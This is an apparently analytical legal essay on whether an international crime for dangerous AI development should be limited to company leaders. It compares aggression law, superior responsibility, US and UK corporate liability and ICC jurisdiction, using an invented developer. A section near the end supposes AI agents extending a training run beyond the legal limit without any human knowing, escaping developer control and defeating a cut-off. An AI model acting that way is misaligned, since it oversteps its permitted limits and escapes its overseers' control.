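The chief executive is the easiest case, except under the indispensable test. If Corvane's founder had already decided to go ahead with the run and would have dismissed any chief executive who refused, the chief executive's approval made no difference. The founder would then be guilty, but the chief executive might not be, despite having given the order.

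The clause should not depend on office, because a controlling shareholder may hold none. A founder who has given up every title but can still replace the directors has the kind of standing power that "in a position effectively to" describes, while a pension fund with three per cent of the shares does not. A controlling shareholder must also act to be guilty, so one who merely collected dividends while the board broke the limit would not be.

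Under the control test, the result for the outside director depends on whether the board really decides or is only told about decisions others have made. Anthropic's directors would more plausibly count as deciding when the policy requires their explicit approval. Under the indispensable test, the result depends on the margin of the vote, as it did for the members of Arvenia's parliament.

The clause would cover a head of safety more clearly the more authority the company gives that person, so the head of safety may meet the control test at one company and fail it at another. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final determination with the chief executive and would probably count as a leader. OpenAI's head of preparedness, a post that SiliconANGLE (2025) described when the company advertised it, sets risk thresholds and determines when a model needs more safeguards, work that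 "feeds directly into decisions" on release. This is a great deal of influence, but it would not be control if the company's leadership can overrule it.

Whether the clause covers the training team lead depends on how tightly the drafters write it. The lead directs the run, perhaps for months, but not the decision to have it. The answer is less certain under the "shape or influence" version, because the lead may have influenced the run's size by telling the chief scientist that a larger one was feasible. The judges would have to decide whether giving technical advice counts as having the power to shape decisions. The American tribunals' focus on actual power suggests that the lead would escape liability, but the Ukrainian captain did not.

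The indispensable test is hardest to apply to the computing supplier. According to the commentary on the draft treaty, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and a single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Anyone planning a frontier model has to assume that these chips will be available. A loose reading of the test would therefore make the head of ASML indispensable to almost every frontier training run, while a strict reading would require the supplier to have contributed to Corvane's own decision, for example by promising computing power on condition that Corvane trained a larger model. The control test covers suppliers only if they have some power over the choice of models, which a cloud company might gain by becoming a large investor.

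The minister would probably fall outside the aggression clause, because running a research programme does not give someone control over the state's political or military action in general. The AI clause would require only control over the project's decisions. Funding the project alone does not prove such control, but a minister who approves its plans each year and appoints its director would meet the test. The clause would also apply to the director, because the definition of "developer" includes public bodies.

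The answer for the person who modified the weights is the same in every column because the leadership clause cannot exclude someone who works alone. Anyone who trains and publishes a model alone has complete control over both decisions. Any exclusion therefore has to come from the definition of the underlying wrong or of a developer.

The draft treaty's lower cap of 10^23 operations for further training would exclude most of these people. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, would need about 73 days at full speed to reach it, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes far less computation. But a rule against publishing dangerous weights would cover someone who republished Corvane's model, however little computing they had used. To limit the offence to leaders of large organisations, the drafters would have to define a developer by the size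 of its computing resources or its staff. A lone modifier who meant to cause mass death would then be outside the AI risk crime, but could still be guilty of omnicide if states ever adopted that crime and the attack succeeded.

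## Arguments for and against confining an AI risk crime to executives

The case for confining an AI risk crime to executives rests on four premises:

- Executives make the dangerous choice.
- The people below them lack the power to change it, or the full picture they would need to judge it.
- No principled line separates guilty from innocent staff further down.
- Researchers would avoid safety work, or leave, if prosecutors could charge them for it.

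"Executives" here means anyone who meets the leadership clause, so a controlling shareholder with no office counts as one.

The argument for confining the crime to executives is mostly right that they make the decisions. Its claim that staff lack the full picture is its weakest, because the people who train and test a model usually learn of its dangers before the people who approve its release. A crime that only leaders can commit, and only if they know the facts, may therefore apply to nobody, since it excludes the staff who know the facts and the leaders may not know them.

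### Who makes the dangerous choice

An engineer who restarts a stalled training run does the same work whether the run is within the agreed limit or a hundred times over it. A run over the limit is unlawful because of its size, which somebody else chose. Justice Jackson treated aggression similarly when he opened the American case at Nuremberg. As Hajdin recounts in Just Security's *The Leadership Clause in the Crime of Aggression*, Jackson said the aim was to reach "the planners and designers, the inciters and leaders", not to incriminate the whole German people.

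Confining the crime to executives suits a decision that a company makes once, such as funding a very large training run, better than it suits danger that builds up from small decisions. For example, a researcher gives a model internet access to save time, an evaluator drops a test that keeps failing, and a team lead shortens a review. Together, these choices may affect the safety of the released model more than the chief executive's approval does.

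Defenders of the limit can reply that executives are responsible for a pattern of deception because they set the deadlines, the staffing and the consequences of a failed test. That is a fair reply, but it does not cover a single deception. If an evaluator forges a result and the chief executive relies on it to release the model, the evaluator made the dangerous choice. A leaders-only crime would rightly spare the chief executive, but it would also spare the evaluator.

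### Staff can refuse, and soldiers often cannot

One engineer can rarely stop a training run, because the company can find another engineer. A soldier can rarely stop an invasion for the same reason, but risks far more by refusing to fight. Dannenbaum points out in *The Crime of Aggression, Humanity, and the Soldier* that soldiers who refuse to kill in an illegal war have no protection from punishment. An AI researcher who refuses to work may lose a salary and valuable shares, but not their liberty. Researchers can also take what they know to a regulator.

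In *The Liability of Ordinary Soldiers for Crimes of Aggression*, Rodin uses the term "liability gap" for the fact that leaders are criminally liable for aggressive war but the soldiers who fight it are not. If this gap is hard to defend for soldiers, it is harder to defend for AI company employees, who are well paid and chose their work.

The best argument for excluding engineers, even though they are free to resign, is that the leadership limit never depended on coercion. The American tribunals at Nuremberg acquitted generals and the directors of IG Farben of the aggression charges, although they were not conscripts, because the judges thought they had not made the policy. The same reasoning applies to an engineer who could have resigned. An engineer's resignation also does not stop a training run. The freedom to refuse may create a moral duty to refuse, and perhaps a professional one,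 but it is a weak basis for convicting someone of endangering humanity.

A leaders-only crime could, however, make it harder for employees to refuse to take part. In many countries an employer may not lawfully dismiss someone for refusing to commit a crime. If continuing an unlawful run is a crime only for leaders, an engineer who disobeys an order to continue it may not have that protection. To protect engineers who refuse without punishing those who comply, the drafters would need to add an explicit right to refuse work on a prohibited run and to report it.

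### Where the knowledge is

Hitler kept his war plans to a small circle, but at an AI developer, lower-level staff tend to learn of the danger first. Testers see that a model can help design a pathogen before anyone else does, and the chief executive may read only a paragraph about it in a summary. Executives know other things, such as how much money is left and whether the company intends to release the model regardless of the test results, so often no one person knows all the relevant facts.

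The difficulty of proving what executives knew depends on the offence. An executive who approves the budget for a training run knows roughly how large it will be, which would help prove a breach of a numerical limit on training. An offence of releasing a dangerous model would be much harder to prove, because the case would depend on what the leaders understood about the model's abilities.

Leaders might also arrange to know less. A company lawyer could advise the chief executive to hear test results only in conversation, or only as "pass" or "fail". The knowledge requirement would create this incentive even without a leadership clause. The clause may make the problem worse, because staff who cannot be guilty have less reason to protect themselves by sending written warnings to their superiors. But staff who can be guilty have a reason to write nothing down, since a warning proves that its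 author knew of the risk. It is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

Defenders of the leadership clause can accept most of this and still keep the clause by changing the knowledge rule, so that a leader who deliberately avoids the facts is as guilty as one who knows them.

### Drawing a line further down

The Farben judges limited the crime of waging war to policy makers partly because they could find no rational dividing line below them. Hajdin made a similar objection to an early proposal by a group of law professors and public figures for a tribunal on Ukraine, which would have tried people who "materially contributed to or shaped" the crime as well as its perpetrators. He argued that "contribution" is a fluid concept that could extend liability too far.

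The US Supreme Court faced the same difficulty in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), when it had to decide which employees could be guilty if a company shipped bad drugs, but it declined to define the class. The majority thought it "too treacherous" even to give examples, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to sort out the cases. So a legal system can work without defining in advance who can be guilty, at least for minor offences. But few governments would accept that for a crime with a maximum sentence of 30 years or life, prosecuted by an international official whose motives they might doubt.

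A legal line can be workable without a principled reason for its exact position, however. Drivers can obey a speed limit of 50 even though nobody can prove that it should be 50 rather than 52. British financial regulators draw a line by listing the jobs that count as senior management functions. A second tier, the Certification Regime, covers other staff who could do significant harm to the firm or its customers. An AI law might benefit from a similar tier for people who run safety tests or guard a model's weights.

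The British experience with that second tier is discouraging. According to the UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), firms with many certified staff reported thousands of individual assessments a year, and several respondents said the certificate had become a formality. The government intends to take the scheme out of statute and let the regulators design a lighter replacement. Many of the 58 respondents were firms that bear the cost, so their view is not neutral. A minority warned that individual accountability would suffer.

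The expert definition of ecocide in the Stop Ecocide Foundation's *Commentary and Core Text* (2021) applies to people of any rank. It limits guilt according to how much danger an act creates and what the person knew about that danger.

A line can therefore be drawn below the leaders, but it is harder to maintain in a treaty than in national law. A treaty cannot keep a list of jobs up to date, and a company can rename a job overnight, whereas a national regulator can revise its list every year. This is a reason for the treaty to cover only leaders and for national law to cover people below them as well. The conviction of a Russian cargo-ship captain in Ukraine showed that control tests also need careful wording.

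### Whether researchers would stay away

Ordinary accomplice rules would leave safety staff unusually exposed to prosecution. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities helps the company release it and creates written proof that they knew about the danger. A colleague who never looks for such dangers is harder to convict. That risk could drive away the people whose work makes a catastrophe less likely.

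The risk that fear of prosecution would drive people away is a good reason to protect safety staff, but a weaker reason to protect everyone below the top. If engineers refused to work on training runs above the limit because they feared prosecution, the law would be working as intended. The drafters could exempt safety work by name, but the same person often improves a model and tests it, and a company could put "safety" in any job title. A leadership clause makes it unnecessary to distinguish safety staff from other employees, but it also shields an engineer who knew exactly how dangerous a run was and was eager to complete it.

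There is little evidence about how many researchers would leave. Britain has held individual bankers to account under its present rules since 2016, and the firms' complaints to the government were largely about paperwork and slow approvals. But bankers who break those rules mostly risk a fine or the loss of a career, and fear of prison could affect people differently.

### Teams with no executive

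A leadership clause based on control can apply to an organization without a board or a chief executive. If six people run a small laboratory and decide everything together, each has real control and counts as a leader. This seems right, since none of them has a superior who makes the choices, though some would call it over-inclusive for such a small group.

An open project in which hundreds of volunteers contribute code and computing power is a harder case, because there may be nobody who can direct it and so nobody the clause covers. The best reply is that a training run above the agreed limit needs a great deal of hardware working together, so somebody usually has to decide when it starts and what it trains. A project with no such person would be outside the crime.

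If the drafters define "developer" to exclude the lone modifier in the table of nine people, ordinary criminal law has to deal with that person. It already covers someone who prepares a poisoning or breaks into a power company's computers, whether or not an AI model helped. It may not cover someone who strips the safeguards from a model and publishes it with no particular victim in mind, in which case countries would need a new offence.

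### An executive who did not know

Superior responsibility, the American responsible corporate officer doctrine and the British senior managers regime all make it easier to hold superiors liable for failing to stop wrongdoing below them. A leadership clause, by contrast, restricts who can be guilty and leaves the rest of the prosecutor's task unchanged.

Suppose the chief executive of Corvane, an invented company, approves a training run just under the agreed computing limit. The early results are poor, and the team lead keeps the run going until it has used ten times the limit. Corvane's computing records show the overrun throughout. A year earlier, an inspector had written to the chief executive about a smaller overrun in another project. The chief executive passed the letter to the head of computing and heard no more about it.

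The table gives the result for three versions of what she learned about the new overrun. It assumes that each rule applies to training limits, though none does today.

| Rule | Staff told her and she let the run continue | She deleted a warning headed "Run over limit" without opening it | Nobody told her |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI risk crime for leaders only | Probably guilty | Unclear | Not guilty |
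| Superior responsibility of a civilian | Guilty, if the team lead's conduct is a crime | Guilty, if the team lead's conduct is a crime | Not guilty |
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, unless she was powerless to prevent it |
| Senior managers regime | Fine or ban | Fine or ban | Fine or ban, if she had not taken reasonable steps |

If a team lead makes a training run ten times larger without asking, and nobody tells the executive, a crime confined to leaders has no offender, because the executive lacks the knowledge and the team lead lacks the position. A prosecutor might argue that anyone able to do this controls the run, but the team lead could answer that breaking the company's rules is not the same as having power under them.

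Britain already has a similar corporate crime. Section 36 of the *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013* punishes a decision that causes a bank, or certain other financial firms, to fail. The Act's official notes confirm that only senior managers can commit it. The firm must actually have failed, the manager must have been aware of that risk, and their conduct must have fallen far below what could reasonably be expected of them. The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

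Section 36 is a useful precedent for confining a company crime to the company's leaders. It also covers a senior manager who could have taken steps to prevent the decision but did not, which the illustrative AI clause does not clearly do. This is why the table entry for the chief executive who let the run continue is only "probably". But section 36 requires an actual failure, and an AI crime with the same requirement could not be prosecuted after a catastrophe that left no court to try the case. A chief executive who was unaware of the risk would escape liability under section 36 too.

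### Superior responsibility

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit if the superiors did not exercise proper control, but it sets different standards for military commanders and civilians. A military commander is liable if he or she knew of the crimes or "should have known" in the circumstances, according to the textbook *Forms of responsibility in international criminal law*. A civilian superior must have known, or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated", that subordinates were committing crimes or about to do so, according to the text in Public.Law's *Rome Statute*.

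The crimes must also concern activities within the superior's effective responsibility and control, and the superior must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes, repress them or refer them to the authorities for prosecution.

Corvane's chief executive is a civilian, so the civilian standard applies to her. If she deleted the message unread, that would be conscious disregard, because its heading clearly indicated the overrun. If nobody told her, the inspector's old letter would not be enough to make her liable, since it concerned another project. She would be more likely to be liable under the military standard, because a commander with that letter on file might well have been expected to check.

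Article 28 of the Rome Statute would add little to an AI risk crime that only leaders can commit. It holds superiors responsible for their subordinates' crimes, but a team lead who doesn't qualify as a leader could not commit this one, so the chief executive would have no crime to answer for. Article 28 would help only if the subordinate were also a leader, such as a chief scientist with real power over what the company trains.

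The simplest fix is to copy the civilian standard into the AI crime. Leaders who took part in a breach would then be guilty if they knew the facts or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. This would remove most of the incentive to stay ignorant, without punishing leaders whose staff had deceived them.

### The responsible corporate officer doctrine

American courts have gone much further in cases about food and drugs. Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, although it could not agree on whether the company itself was guilty. The US Supreme Court upheld his conviction. It held that the statute placed the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a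 public danger", and that everyone with a "responsible share" in the unlawful transaction was guilty. Justice Murphy dissented, objecting that guilt is personal and that there was no proof Dotterweich had ever known of the shipments.

John Park, the defendant in the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 16 warehouses. Inspectors wrote to him in 1970 about rats and mice in the Philadelphia warehouse. They found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse in 1971, and traces of them again in March 1972, after a second warning letter. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates". The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him 50 dollars on each.

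The justices upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. The prosecutor did not have to prove that he knew of the rodents or personally did anything wrong, only that his position gave him the authority and responsibility to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. He could have argued that he was "powerless" to act, because the statute did not demand what was objectively impossible. The earlier Philadelphia letter mattered because it showed that he could not safely rely on his subordinates.

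Corvane's chief executive is in nearly the same position. She could have installed an automatic cut-off at the limit, so she was not powerless, and the inspector's letter would undermine any defence that she had trusted her staff. But the doctrine also covers people below her. The team lead, and probably the head of computing, could have stopped the run, so they would be guilty as well.

Justice Stewart objected in his *Park* dissent that the trial judge had told jurors to convict if Park had a "responsible relation to the situation", without explaining what that meant. He thought this amounted to telling them to find Park guilty if they concluded that he was guilty. Such vagueness is easier to tolerate under a statute like that one, where a first offence carried at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. An international crime with a possible life sentence would need a much clearer test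 and proof of a guilty mind.

### The senior managers regime

Parliament tightened Britain's rules for bankers after the financial crisis. Section 66A of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 (*Misconduct*, 2020) allows a regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), to act against a senior manager if the firm broke a relevant requirement in an area the manager was responsible for. The FCA must also show that the manager did not take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. This "duty of responsibility" came into force on 10 May 2016, according to the FCA's *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017).

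An earlier version of the rule contained a "presumption of responsibility", under which managers would have had to show they had acted properly. PA Consulting's *Senior manager regime* records that the Treasury replaced it with the present duty, under which the regulator must prove its case. Doyle Clayton's *How senior management in regulated finance can comply with dual regulation*, a law firm's guide, describes the test as objective, meaning that it depends on what a reasonable senior manager with the same role, responsibilities and knowledge would have done. The sanctions include a large fine and a ban from such work, but a finding of misconduct is not a criminal conviction.

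Corvane's chief executive would probably be liable here even if nobody had told her about the overrun, because a reasonable manager who had received the inspector's letter would have checked other projects. If she had set up a cut-off and ordered regular audits, and the team lead had evaded both, she would probably not be liable. The American doctrine might lead to the same result through its "powerless" defence, but a defendant would have to produce evidence first.

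The FCA can act against ordinary employees if they broke its conduct rules themselves or were "knowingly concerned" in the firm's breach. A senior manager, by contrast, may be liable for carelessness about other people's conduct. That is a sensible way to divide responsibility in a company where managers have power over work that their staff know in more detail.

The regime's future looks fairly secure. The UK government and the regulators want to halve its administrative burden, but they have kept the principle of individual accountability. Proposals described in Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) would let firms notify the regulators of some senior appointments instead of seeking approval, but those managers would still have the same duties.

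### When an AI agent causes the overrun

AI agents now do part of the research at frontier developers, so an agent rather than a person may decide to extend a run. If an agent kept Corvane's run going after the early results disappointed, it would have no legal guilt, because the ICC can try only human beings, and no human might have known what it had done.

The use of AI agents strengthens the case for a leaders-only crime in one respect. When software does more of the work, the leadership clause excludes fewer employees, and the people who decide what the agents may do bear more of the responsibility. But using agents also widens the gap between what executives know and what is done under them. Article 28 of the Rome Statute would not help, because it holds superiors responsible for crimes committed by their subordinates, and an AI agent cannot commit a crime.

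Krook, who favours liability without proof of fault, compares agents that escape a developer's control to chemicals that leak into rivers or the air, for which manufacturers are already strictly liable. He thinks such a rule would make developers more proactive about public safety, but he also gives the counterargument that researchers are already trying to make these systems safe. The two points conflict only if precautions make no difference. A developer that limits an agent's computing budget is plainly safer than one that does not, and a rule should reward that precaution.

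The American and British rules suit this case better than Article 28 because neither depends on a subordinate's crime. A chief executive who gave AI agents unlimited access to the company's computers would have failed to take the obvious step of restricting it. A chief executive whose agents defeated a well-designed cut-off might honestly say that she had been powerless to stop them.

### A leaders-only crime with national offences beside it

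The international crime could apply only to people who control a developer's decisions to train or release frontier models, and only if they knew the facts of a serious breach or consciously disregarded clear information about it. It would also cover leaders who, with that knowledge, let an unlawful training run continue when they could have stopped it.

National law would deal with everyone else through separate offences based on what each person did. It could punish staff who forge or hide safety results, disable the equipment that measures computing, or publish weights they know are banned, and managers who retaliate against employees for refusing prohibited work. Contributing to a dangerous project would not be enough to commit any of these offences, so a researcher who tested a model honestly and reported the results would not be liable under them. A regulator with powers like the FCA's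 could fine or ban senior managers who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach, including those whose agents caused it.

The treaty would have to state that staff could not be charged with the international crime itself under national law. Otherwise countries could repeat Ukraine's early convictions of guards and truck repairers.

Under this arrangement, Corvane's team lead could face a national charge for deliberately breaking the limit or concealing the overrun. If nobody had told the chief executive, she would not be guilty of the international crime, but she could lose her career for ignoring the lesson of the inspector's letter. Enforcement is the weak point, because a government that wanted its own developer to win a race, or ran the project itself, would have little interest in prosecuting anyone under national law. The leaders-only crime might then be the only one left,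 and everyone below the leaders would escape prosecution.

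## Who could be tried for an AI risk crime under aggression-style jurisdiction

A crime that only leaders can commit is of little use unless a court can try them. If states copied the jurisdiction rules for aggression along with its leadership clause, the ICC could try almost nobody who runs a frontier developer. Most leading developers are in four countries, and the rules would shield executives in all four.

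### Where the leading developers are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, and DeepSeek and Alibaba are Chinese. Neither country belongs to the Court, so a clause like Article 15 bis(5) would put their citizens, and every training run on their territory, outside the Court's jurisdiction. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, has its headquarters in London, and the developer Mistral is French. Britain and France belong to the Court, but the UN Treaty Collection does not list either among the 49 states that have accepted the Kampala amendments. According to Parliamentarians for Global Action's *United Kingdom and the Rome Statute*, Britain has ratified none of seven amendments adopted since 2010, including several that only add banned weapons to the list of war crimes. Britain therefore seems unlikely to move quickly to accept a crime aimed at its own technology companies.

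The table is based on the assumptions that each state would treat an AI risk crime as it has treated aggression, that each state's developers train their models in that state, and that the Security Council takes no action.

| Home state | Member of the ICC | Has accepted the aggression amendments | Could the ICC try its executives under the aggression rules? | Could it under the rules for the other three crimes? |
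|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No | No | No | Only for acts in a member state |
| China | No | No | No | Only for acts in a member state |
| United Kingdom | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| France | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Germany, for comparison | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless Germany opts out | Yes |

The wide reading of the aggression rules, under which the victim state's acceptance is enough for jurisdiction, would help a prosecutor very little. Unlike an invasion, a training run may involve only one state, and nobody outside that state has yet been harmed. A prosecutor could try to argue that publishing a model's weights happens in every country where people can download them. On the wide reading, that argument might expose a British or French executive to prosecution, but not an American or Chinese one.

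Jurisdiction depends on the defendant's nationality and where the crime happens, not on where the company has its headquarters. A German who ran an American laboratory would be exempt because the training took place in the United States, and an American who ran a German laboratory would be exempt because of their nationality. Even a German running a German company could avoid trial by training on computers rented in a non-member state.

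ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, is perhaps the most important AI business in any of the 49 states. The "control or direct" version of the leadership clause would exclude its managers because they have no say in which models anyone trains.

### A new crime under Article 121(5)

Even if states rejected the Kampala rules and simply added an AI crime to the Rome Statute, the Court's jurisdiction over that crime would still be narrower than its jurisdiction over genocide.

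For the other three crimes, the Court has jurisdiction if the conduct occurred in a member state. This allowed it to issue a warrant for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, over the war in Gaza, because Palestine is a member, although Israel is not. Its prosecutor has also sought a warrant for Myanmar's military ruler, Min Aung Hlaing, because the army drove many Rohingya into Bangladesh, a member. If dangerous AI development had been on the original list, an American chief executive who trained a model in Norway could face trial in The Hague.

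Article 121(5) prevents a crime added later from working this way, because the Court could not try the new crime if it was committed by the citizens or on the territory of a member that had not accepted it.

The paragraph mentions only *members* that have not accepted the crime. Read literally, it would let the Court try an American for a training run in Norway, if Norway had accepted the crime, but not a Briton who did the same thing, if Britain had not. When the member states added war crimes in 2010, they avoided this difference by recording their understanding that non-members would have the same exemption. If they did so again, the AI crime would cover only citizens of accepting states who acted in accepting states. That is roughly the narrow reading of the aggression rules, without the Kampala compromise.

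Widening an existing crime would not avoid the problem. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt work on superintelligence, wrote the 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A footnote suggests extending crimes against humanity to a researcher who deliberately seeks superintelligence "at the expense of the people of Earth". That would amend Article 7 of the Rome Statute, so Article 121(5) would apply too. The wider crime would still not cover an executive who honestly hoped that the system would be safe.

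The ordinary rule may also change. In Justice in Conflict's *ICC member states must reject US terms to weaken the Court's jurisdiction* (2026), Mark Kersten reports that the United States wants an amendment barring the Court from trying citizens of non-members, wherever the crime took place. This would extend the nationality half of the aggression exclusion to every crime. Kersten, who opposes the demand, noted on 25 November that no member had publicly ruled out negotiating over the Statute.

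The sanctions that the US announced against the International Criminal Court in October take effect on 7 April 2027. The Court's members met on 30 November to discuss how to delay or soften them (van den Berg, *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions*, 2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, has said the campaign will continue "until Americans are threatened no longer" (AFP, *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). An AI crime that could put the heads of America's most valuable companies on trial would be a much larger threat than anything the Court has attempted against Americans so far.

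### Pearce's case for learning from the Court

Pearce concedes in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* that putting dangerous AI development under an international criminal court is politically "improbable," but he thinks anyone designing an AI treaty should still study the ICC closely.

People who propose limits on AI training usually take nuclear and chemical weapons inspections as their model. Pearce, of the Australian National University's law college, thinks this analogy is incomplete because private companies are likely to do most of the development. A cap on computing power would have to bind companies and individual researchers as well as governments. The ICC is the leading example of an international body that enforces obligations on anyone other than a state.

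He would borrow the rule that national authorities act first and the international body steps in only if they fail. He also recommends the duties in Part 9 of the Rome Statute, under which members must arrest suspects and help to collect evidence. A breach of an AI treaty might involve a data centre in one country, programmers in a second and a company in a third, so enforcement could fail if the other two did not have to cooperate. Without international oversight, a company could also do its unlawful work where the rules are lax and profit from it elsewhere. (The exclusion of non-members in the aggression rules would make that easier.)

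Part 9 is less useful than he suggests, because it binds only members, and most of the data centres that matter are in the United States and China. National priority is better to borrow, since any treaty could include it. But it depends on the international body being able to step in when a government protects its own company, and the largest AI states would refuse to grant that power.

Pearce also recognises that the ICC tries people, while an AI treaty would mostly concern corporations, and that training too large a model may seem far less heinous than genocide. For an AI treaty, he has in mind a penalty closer to the fines in the European Union's AI Act than to prison.

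### What the law punishes now

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 35 million euros for banned uses of AI, or seven per cent of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. The limits for developers of general-purpose models are 15 million euros and three per cent. The Act creates no criminal offence, but it leaves national governments to set the penalties for many breaches, so any of them could add one.

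California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also rely on civil penalties against large developers. New York's penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation. Neither law makes it a crime for an executive to train or release a dangerous model, although an executive who lied to investigators could face ordinary criminal charges. A developer that spends billions on computing could treat such penalties as a business cost, which is one argument for making executives personally liable.

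### Making governments punish their own developers

The United States and China could accept a treaty that required each government to prosecute its own developers, since no foreign court would gain power over their citizens. No other route seems to have a realistic chance of covering the executives of the largest companies. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which both countries have joined, is a good precedent because it requires members to pass criminal laws against the activities it prohibits, including when their own citizens carry them out abroad.

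MIRI's draft is less definite about punishment. Article IX obliges each government to set penalties that deter "domestic researchers and organizations" from restricted research, and to change its laws if necessary. The commentary says these penalties may need to be severe, and cites the fines and imprisonment that America's 1946 Atomic Energy Act set for disclosing nuclear secrets. Article IV obliges governments to prohibit training runs above the limit but does not mention penalties, so a government could comply with it by shutting down an unlawful run without punishing the chief executive.

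The draft has no leadership limit, and it singles out researchers for penalties, though a leadership clause would mostly protect them. By the commentary's estimate, the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Each government would write its own law, so one could jail junior staff while another fined only companies.

The draft also lacks a rule like the one in the UN Convention against Torture, which requires a state to extradite a suspect it finds on its territory or consider prosecuting the suspect itself. With that rule, a chief executive protected at home might still risk arrest on a business trip. The draft protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum, and they could supply evidence for a case, but another government could not bring the case without jurisdiction.

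The draft's other enforcement measures apply to governments. Its Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, can call for sanctions, demand closer monitoring or require a state to give up AI hardware. But the Council acts by consensus, so either country could probably block a finding against itself, just as each can veto a Security Council resolution.

As a last resort, Article XII of the draft treaty allows a government with credible evidence of a prohibited project to sabotage it, seize the chips or bomb the site. Members promise not to treat such "Protective Actions" as acts of aggression, but that promise could not bind a state outside the treaty, and the Rome Statute lists bombardment as an example of aggression. The draft also relies on a right of pre-emptive self-defence that many governments reject. A president who ordered such a strike could therefore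 meet the definition of the crime of aggression, while the executive whose data centre was destroyed would have committed no international crime.

### A special tribunal

Ukraine's tribunal for aggression relies on Ukraine's power to try crimes committed on its own territory, so it does not need Russia's consent. An AI tribunal would need a state willing to lend it the same power. If Corvane, the invented Arvenian company, trained its model in Tolm, Tolm could do this. If Corvane trained it at home, the natural state to do so would be Arvenia, whose government had allowed the training run.

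Tolm could still claim jurisdiction on the ground that a foreign training run threatened its security, as states sometimes do over people who forge their currency abroad. But this is a weak basis for trying someone over a risk that every country shares, and Arvenia would certainly dispute it. Tolm would have a much stronger claim if Corvane's model had already killed people there, but by then the tribunal would be too late to prevent the harm.

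An AI tribunal could indict a company's chief executive immediately, because chief executives don't have the personal immunity from foreign courts that protects a serving president. This would be an advantage over the special tribunal for aggression against Ukraine. The AI tribunal would still have to arrest the accused or try them in absentia.

### Security Council referral

A Security Council referral can give the ICC jurisdiction over aggression without the consent of the states involved. An AI crime would need a similar provision, because Article 121(5), read literally, exempts members that have not accepted a new crime from the court's jurisdiction over it, regardless of how the case reaches the court.

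The United States, China, Britain and France are permanent members of the Security Council, so each could veto the referral of its own developers. A referral could still work against a project in a smaller state that had not joined an AI treaty, since the United States and China might both want to stop the project and would risk nothing by referring it. Stopping it would have some value for safety, but the defendants would correctly point out that the states referring them had trained far larger models without facing any court.

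### Agreeing the definition first

The Rome Statute listed aggression as a crime in 1998, but the Court did not gain jurisdiction over it until 2018. The treaty allows new crimes to be added faster. A proposed amendment needs three months' notice, the members can adopt it at their next meeting, and it takes effect for each state a year after that state accepts it. If governments agreed quickly, the Court could have jurisdiction over some people within about fifteen months. Aggression took longer because governments disagreed, and because negotiators at Kampala also required thirty acceptances and a second decision.

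Settling the definition first makes agreement easier, because nobody can yet go to prison under it, and lets national parliaments adopt the text without waiting for an international court. A ready definition is also useful in an emergency. The lawyers who designed Ukraine's tribunal took its definition from Article 8 bis, although the ICC could not use that article against Russia's leaders. In the 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI makes a similar case for drafting an AI treaty now. It admits that the political will does not yet exist, but wants a text ready for governments if they become alarmed.

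The disadvantage of delaying activation is that an AI company could use the interval to train the model that the prohibition was meant to prevent, just as Russia annexed Crimea before the Court had jurisdiction over aggression.

The definition could also go out of date. Article 8 bis uses a list of acts that the General Assembly adopted in 1974, and invasions in 2018 still looked much like invasions did then. A cap on computation would go out of date much faster, because better training methods keep producing more capable models from the same number of operations. The aggression amendments were adopted at Kampala in 2010 and activated in 2018. If a computation cap also took eight years to activate, it would probably be useless by the time a court could apply it.

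The treaty should therefore contain only the parts that go out of date slowly, such as the leadership clause and the rule on knowledge, and refer to the limits in force when a run begins. If computation stopped being a good measure of danger, the states would still have to negotiate again.

A weak first stage can also discourage the next one. *Statement by NGOs on lessons learnt from Kampala* argues that the narrow jurisdiction over aggression has deterred states from ratifying, presumably because ratifying gives them so little protection. A first stage could even become permanent. Under one option discussed in an ICC paper for the Kampala conference, the court could have taken Security Council referrals a year after the first ratification, but other cases only once seven-eighths of its members had ratified. That would now require 110 ratifications, and there are 49, so the Council would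 still control every case.

MIRI sketches a different order for its own treaty, as a hypothetical path without dates. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration and exchanges of information, then notify each other of large training runs, then negotiate limits while testing ways to verify them. The binding agreement would come only in the fourth stage. This order suits a criminal law better than the aggression sequence in one respect, because a prosecutor would need some way to measure a secret run to prove its size. But MIRI also warns in the commentary that monitoring will get harder as AI improves, so a slow first stage could make the later ones impossible.

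States could shorten the wait by agreeing on the definition early and letting it take effect for each country that accepts it, with no minimum number of acceptances and no later vote on activation. The crime of aggression needed a second decision in 2017, which let France and Britain insist on a narrower rule in return for joining the consensus. The home states of AI developers would have at least as much reason to do the same.
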